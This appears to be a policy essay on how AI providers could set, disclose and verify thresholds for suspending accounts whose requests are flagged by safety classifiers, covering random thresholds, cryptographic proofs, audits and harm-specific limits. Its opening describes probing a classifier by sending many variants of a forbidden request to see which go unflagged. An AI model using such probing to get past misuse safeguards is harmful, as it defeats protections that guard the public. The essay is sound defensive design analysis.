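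The main danger is that people who want to break the rules could use the flag count to test the classifier. Someone could send 100 versions of a forbidden request and see which ones weren't flagged. Some customers can already do this to a limited extent. When an organisation doesn't let OpenAI retain its data, OpenAI may return a specific error code for a single request that looks like suspicious cybersecurity activity.

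A provider could slow such tests by showing only weekly totals, rounded to the nearest ten, so someone misusing the service would have to send each version several times. The rounding would hardly matter to a firm with 200 false flags a day. The provider could also reserve the examples for established customers, although new customers may need them most.

### A safe harbour or a random threshold

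A provider could publish a safe harbour, a level of conduct at which it promises not to act, and keep its actual threshold secret. For example, a provider that suspends accounts with more than 500 flags a month could promise not to suspend any with 300 or fewer. Italy offered small businesses a similar promise about audits, except that the figure it published was the real threshold. Alternatively, a provider could draw a new threshold at random for each account every month and publish only the range. None of the five large AI providers does either.

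Suppose the tutoring firm collects 250 flags in a normal month but 450 in the month before chemistry exams, nearly all of them false. A misuser, meanwhile, wants to send as many forbidden requests as possible without losing an account. The random threshold can be any whole number from 300 to 700, with equal probability. (These figures are illustrative.)

| What the provider publishes | Firm's risk of suspension in the exam month | Most flags the misuser can safely collect | Misuser's monthly risk at 500 flags |
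|---|---|---|---|
| The exact threshold of 500 | None | 500 | None |
| A safe harbour of 300, with a secret threshold of 500 | None, but the firm doesn't know this | 300, or about 500 after testing | None |
| A range of 300 to 700, with a new draw each month | 37% | 300 | 50% |

With the safe harbour, the firm might turn away lawful questions in the exam month to cut its flags from 450 to 300, even though it was never at risk of suspension. The misuser can still find the real threshold by testing with cheap accounts.

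Customers can't find a random threshold by testing, because it is redrawn each month. A misuser who collected 400 flags every month would keep an account for about four months on average. But the firm would also have more than a one in three chance of suspension in the exam month, and a competitor with the same record might escape. It would be hard to convince the firm that this was fair.

A narrower range of 450 to 550 would remove the firm's risk, but the misuser could then safely collect 450 flags. Customers are safe below the bottom of any range, so any allowance for an honest firm's bad month is also available to a misuser. Both designs also depend on the provider recognising accounts that belong together, since each account would otherwise have its own allowance.

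Random thresholds make more sense if crossing one leads to a review. The firm would then face a 37% chance that someone reads its flagged requests, and a competent reviewer should clear the firm but not the misuser.

Customers would also need some assurance that the draw was honest. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that a dishonest organisation can repeat a random draw on a computer until it gets the result it wants. A provider that wanted to drop a customer with 310 flags could claim that month's threshold happened to be 305.

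Their remedy is to calculate the result from several numbers that the organisation can't choose or change after the fact. An AI provider could apply it like this:

threshold = 300 + remainder of h(s, r, a) ÷ 401

Here s is a secret number that the provider locks in before the month begins, a is the customer's account number, and r is a public random number, such as one of those the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes every few minutes. The function h is a fixed calculation that turns the three into one large, unpredictable number. Dividing that number by 401 leaves a remainder between 0 and 400, and adding 300 gives a threshold between 300 and 700. When the month is over, the provider reveals s, and a suspended customer can repeat the calculation.

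### Telling only verified customers

A provider could reveal its exact threshold only to customers whose identity it has checked and who have signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI already vets customers for other purposes. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved organisations access to specialised cybersecurity models, and OpenAI also has a special access programme for life scientists who need a less restricted service. When OpenAI describes these programmes in its guides, it does not promise to reveal thresholds.

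If a provider tells customers the threshold in confidence, one of them may leak it. If each customer has a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 20 customers and over 99% with 1,000. The provider could limit the damage by setting a separate threshold for each customer, so that a leak would reveal only that customer's threshold.

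Vetting also takes time and money, so large companies would probably get the information first. A two-person start-up may have more to fear from a suspension, but it may also have less evidence of good conduct to show the provider. A firm that is still deciding which model to build on might not qualify.

### Blocking one end user first

If one pupil caused 300 of the tutoring firm's 450 flags, blocking that pupil could save the firm's account without revealing any threshold. OpenAI blocks individual users in this way for customers who send it per-user identifiers. Blocking individuals helps much less with false positives, which may be scattered among thousands of pupils, none of whom has enough flags to justify a block.

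Counting flags per end user also depends on the customer's honesty. A business that wants to misuse the model can invent end users, and 500 flags spread evenly over 100 made-up identifiers come to only five each. The provider therefore still needs a limit for the whole account.

The most troubling harm is to end users whom the provider blocks by mistake. A pupil has no contract with the provider and may not know which company runs the model. OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier, so a pupil blocked there would depend on the tutoring firm to find a way around the mistake. A provider that adopts this design should offer end users an appeal, or at least let the customer appeal on their behalf.

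### Proving that a secret rule is the real one

A suspended customer may wonder whether the provider followed its secret threshold or just wanted to get rid of them. Kroll and colleagues describe how an organisation could settle this without revealing its rule. They want to guarantee "procedural regularity", meaning that the same rule decides every case and that the organisation fixed it before knowing whom it would affect.

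The method begins with a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The provider feeds its rule into a program that produces a short code and a key. The provider publishes the code and keeps the key secret. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the provider can't later find a different rule that matches it. A court that orders the provider to hand over the rule and the key can then check that the rule is the one the provider committed to.

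Applied to a suspension, the method would have three steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its rule, such as "suspend any account with more than 500 flags in a month".
2. When it suspends the tutoring firm, it publishes commitments to the firm's flag total and to the decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets anyone confirm that this rule and this total lead to this decision, without seeing the rule or the total.

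The firm can then check that the provider used the same commitment for other customers. If the provider had secretly applied a threshold of 200 to the firm, either the commitments wouldn't match or the proof would fail. Customers would also know from a new commitment that the rule had changed, though not how. This is an advantage over publishing a number, since Kroll and colleagues warn that a disclosed rule may be obsolete by the time anyone can analyse it.

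Other researchers have designed similar systems for government secrets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, police and companies commit to their actions in secret surveillance cases, prove that they acted consistently, and jointly calculate statistics for the public. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes records that the public could check against secret rules and that officials couldn't back-date.

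Such proofs can take a lot of computing power. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes earlier work on proofs for machine learning that had not got beyond logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical model. Adding up flags and comparing the total with 500 is simpler still, so a provider could probably prove that step with little computing power. Proving that a large classifier had scored every request correctly would be much harder, and no proof of this kind can cover a reviewer's judgment.

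A more basic limitation is that procedural regularity doesn't make a policy good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. A provider that suspended every business with 200 false flags a day could prove that it had treated them all alike. A provider could also destroy its key or refuse to hand it over. This would show that it was uncooperative, and a court might hold that against it, but the customer still wouldn't know the rule.

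### Could an auditor check suspensions?

Auditors can check whether the flags were right. Suppose an auditor picks 200 suspended business accounts at random, reads the flagged requests, and finds that ten of the customers had broken no rule. The estimated error rate is 5%, and the true rate probably lies between about 3% and 9%. Anthropic's figures on appeals can't provide this estimate. The auditor could publish the result without revealing the threshold.

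In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by AI companies about safety. A provider could use the same format for claims about suspensions, for instance that a person always reads the flagged requests before the provider suspends a business.

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors unusual access to confidential information, but that access does not appear to cover customer suspensions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A provider could justify a confidential audit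 of its suspension thresholds on the same grounds, but Anthropic's evaluators are there to report on the risks of building its models.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture comes somewhat closer. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the arrangement includes tests of model safeguards, and embedded evaluators can verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments. Testing whether safeguards stop misuse is different from testing whether they lead to the suspension of innocent customers, but an evaluator with this much access could presumably do both.

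OpenAI chose four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's description of the initial scope as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", which excludes what customers do with the models.

These early assessments also show what could go wrong with an audit of suspensions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe how they depended on the redacted evidence. An audit of suspensions should need fewer redactions, because an error rate reveals much less than details of how a company develops its models.

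Critics also doubt the assessors' independence and access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, said that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, close ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point would apply to any voluntary audit of suspensions, because a provider that disliked the findings could decline to renew the arrangement unless a law or its contracts with customers required it to continue.

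### Different limits for different harms

Most of these designs work better for violations whose harm adds up, such as spam, than for those where a single success could be a disaster. If each spam message does $1 of harm, a limit of 300 messages a month caps the harm from one account at $300 a month, whether or not the provider publishes the limit.

If each attempt to get help with weapons has a chance q of getting past the model's safeguards, however, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

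1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after five attempts, 18% after 20, and 95% after 300. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and a misuser who learns from each refusal would do better. A safe harbour of 300 flags might therefore be reasonable for spam but reckless for nerve agents.

A threshold of 20 leaves an 18% chance of disaster even if it is secret. For such requests, the provider should publish a rule that it will act on the first confirmed violation.

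Honest customers then need a different kind of protection. The provider could immediately block the pupil who sent the suspicious chemistry question, have a person read the question within hours, and suspend the firm only if it found evidence that the firm itself was involved. A mistake would then interrupt one pupil's revision for an afternoon instead of cutting off all 50,000 pupils.

For spam and insults, a provider could combine a published safe harbour with private flag counts and a warning. Some misusers would collect as many flags as the safe harbour allowed, but the harm would be limited, and honest firms could plan their screening. OpenAI already applies special checks to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so separate rules for different subjects would not be a radical change.

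It can be hard to decide which rule applies. A request to find weaknesses in a computer network could be a routine test or preparation for an attack. A serious cyberattack can also consist of many requests that each look harmless, and neither a generous limit on flags nor a rule about the first violation would catch it. And a provider could take away a customer's safe harbour without changing the limit, by moving a subject to the stricter category. It would therefore have to publish which subjects belong in each category and, except in an emergency, warn customers before moving one.
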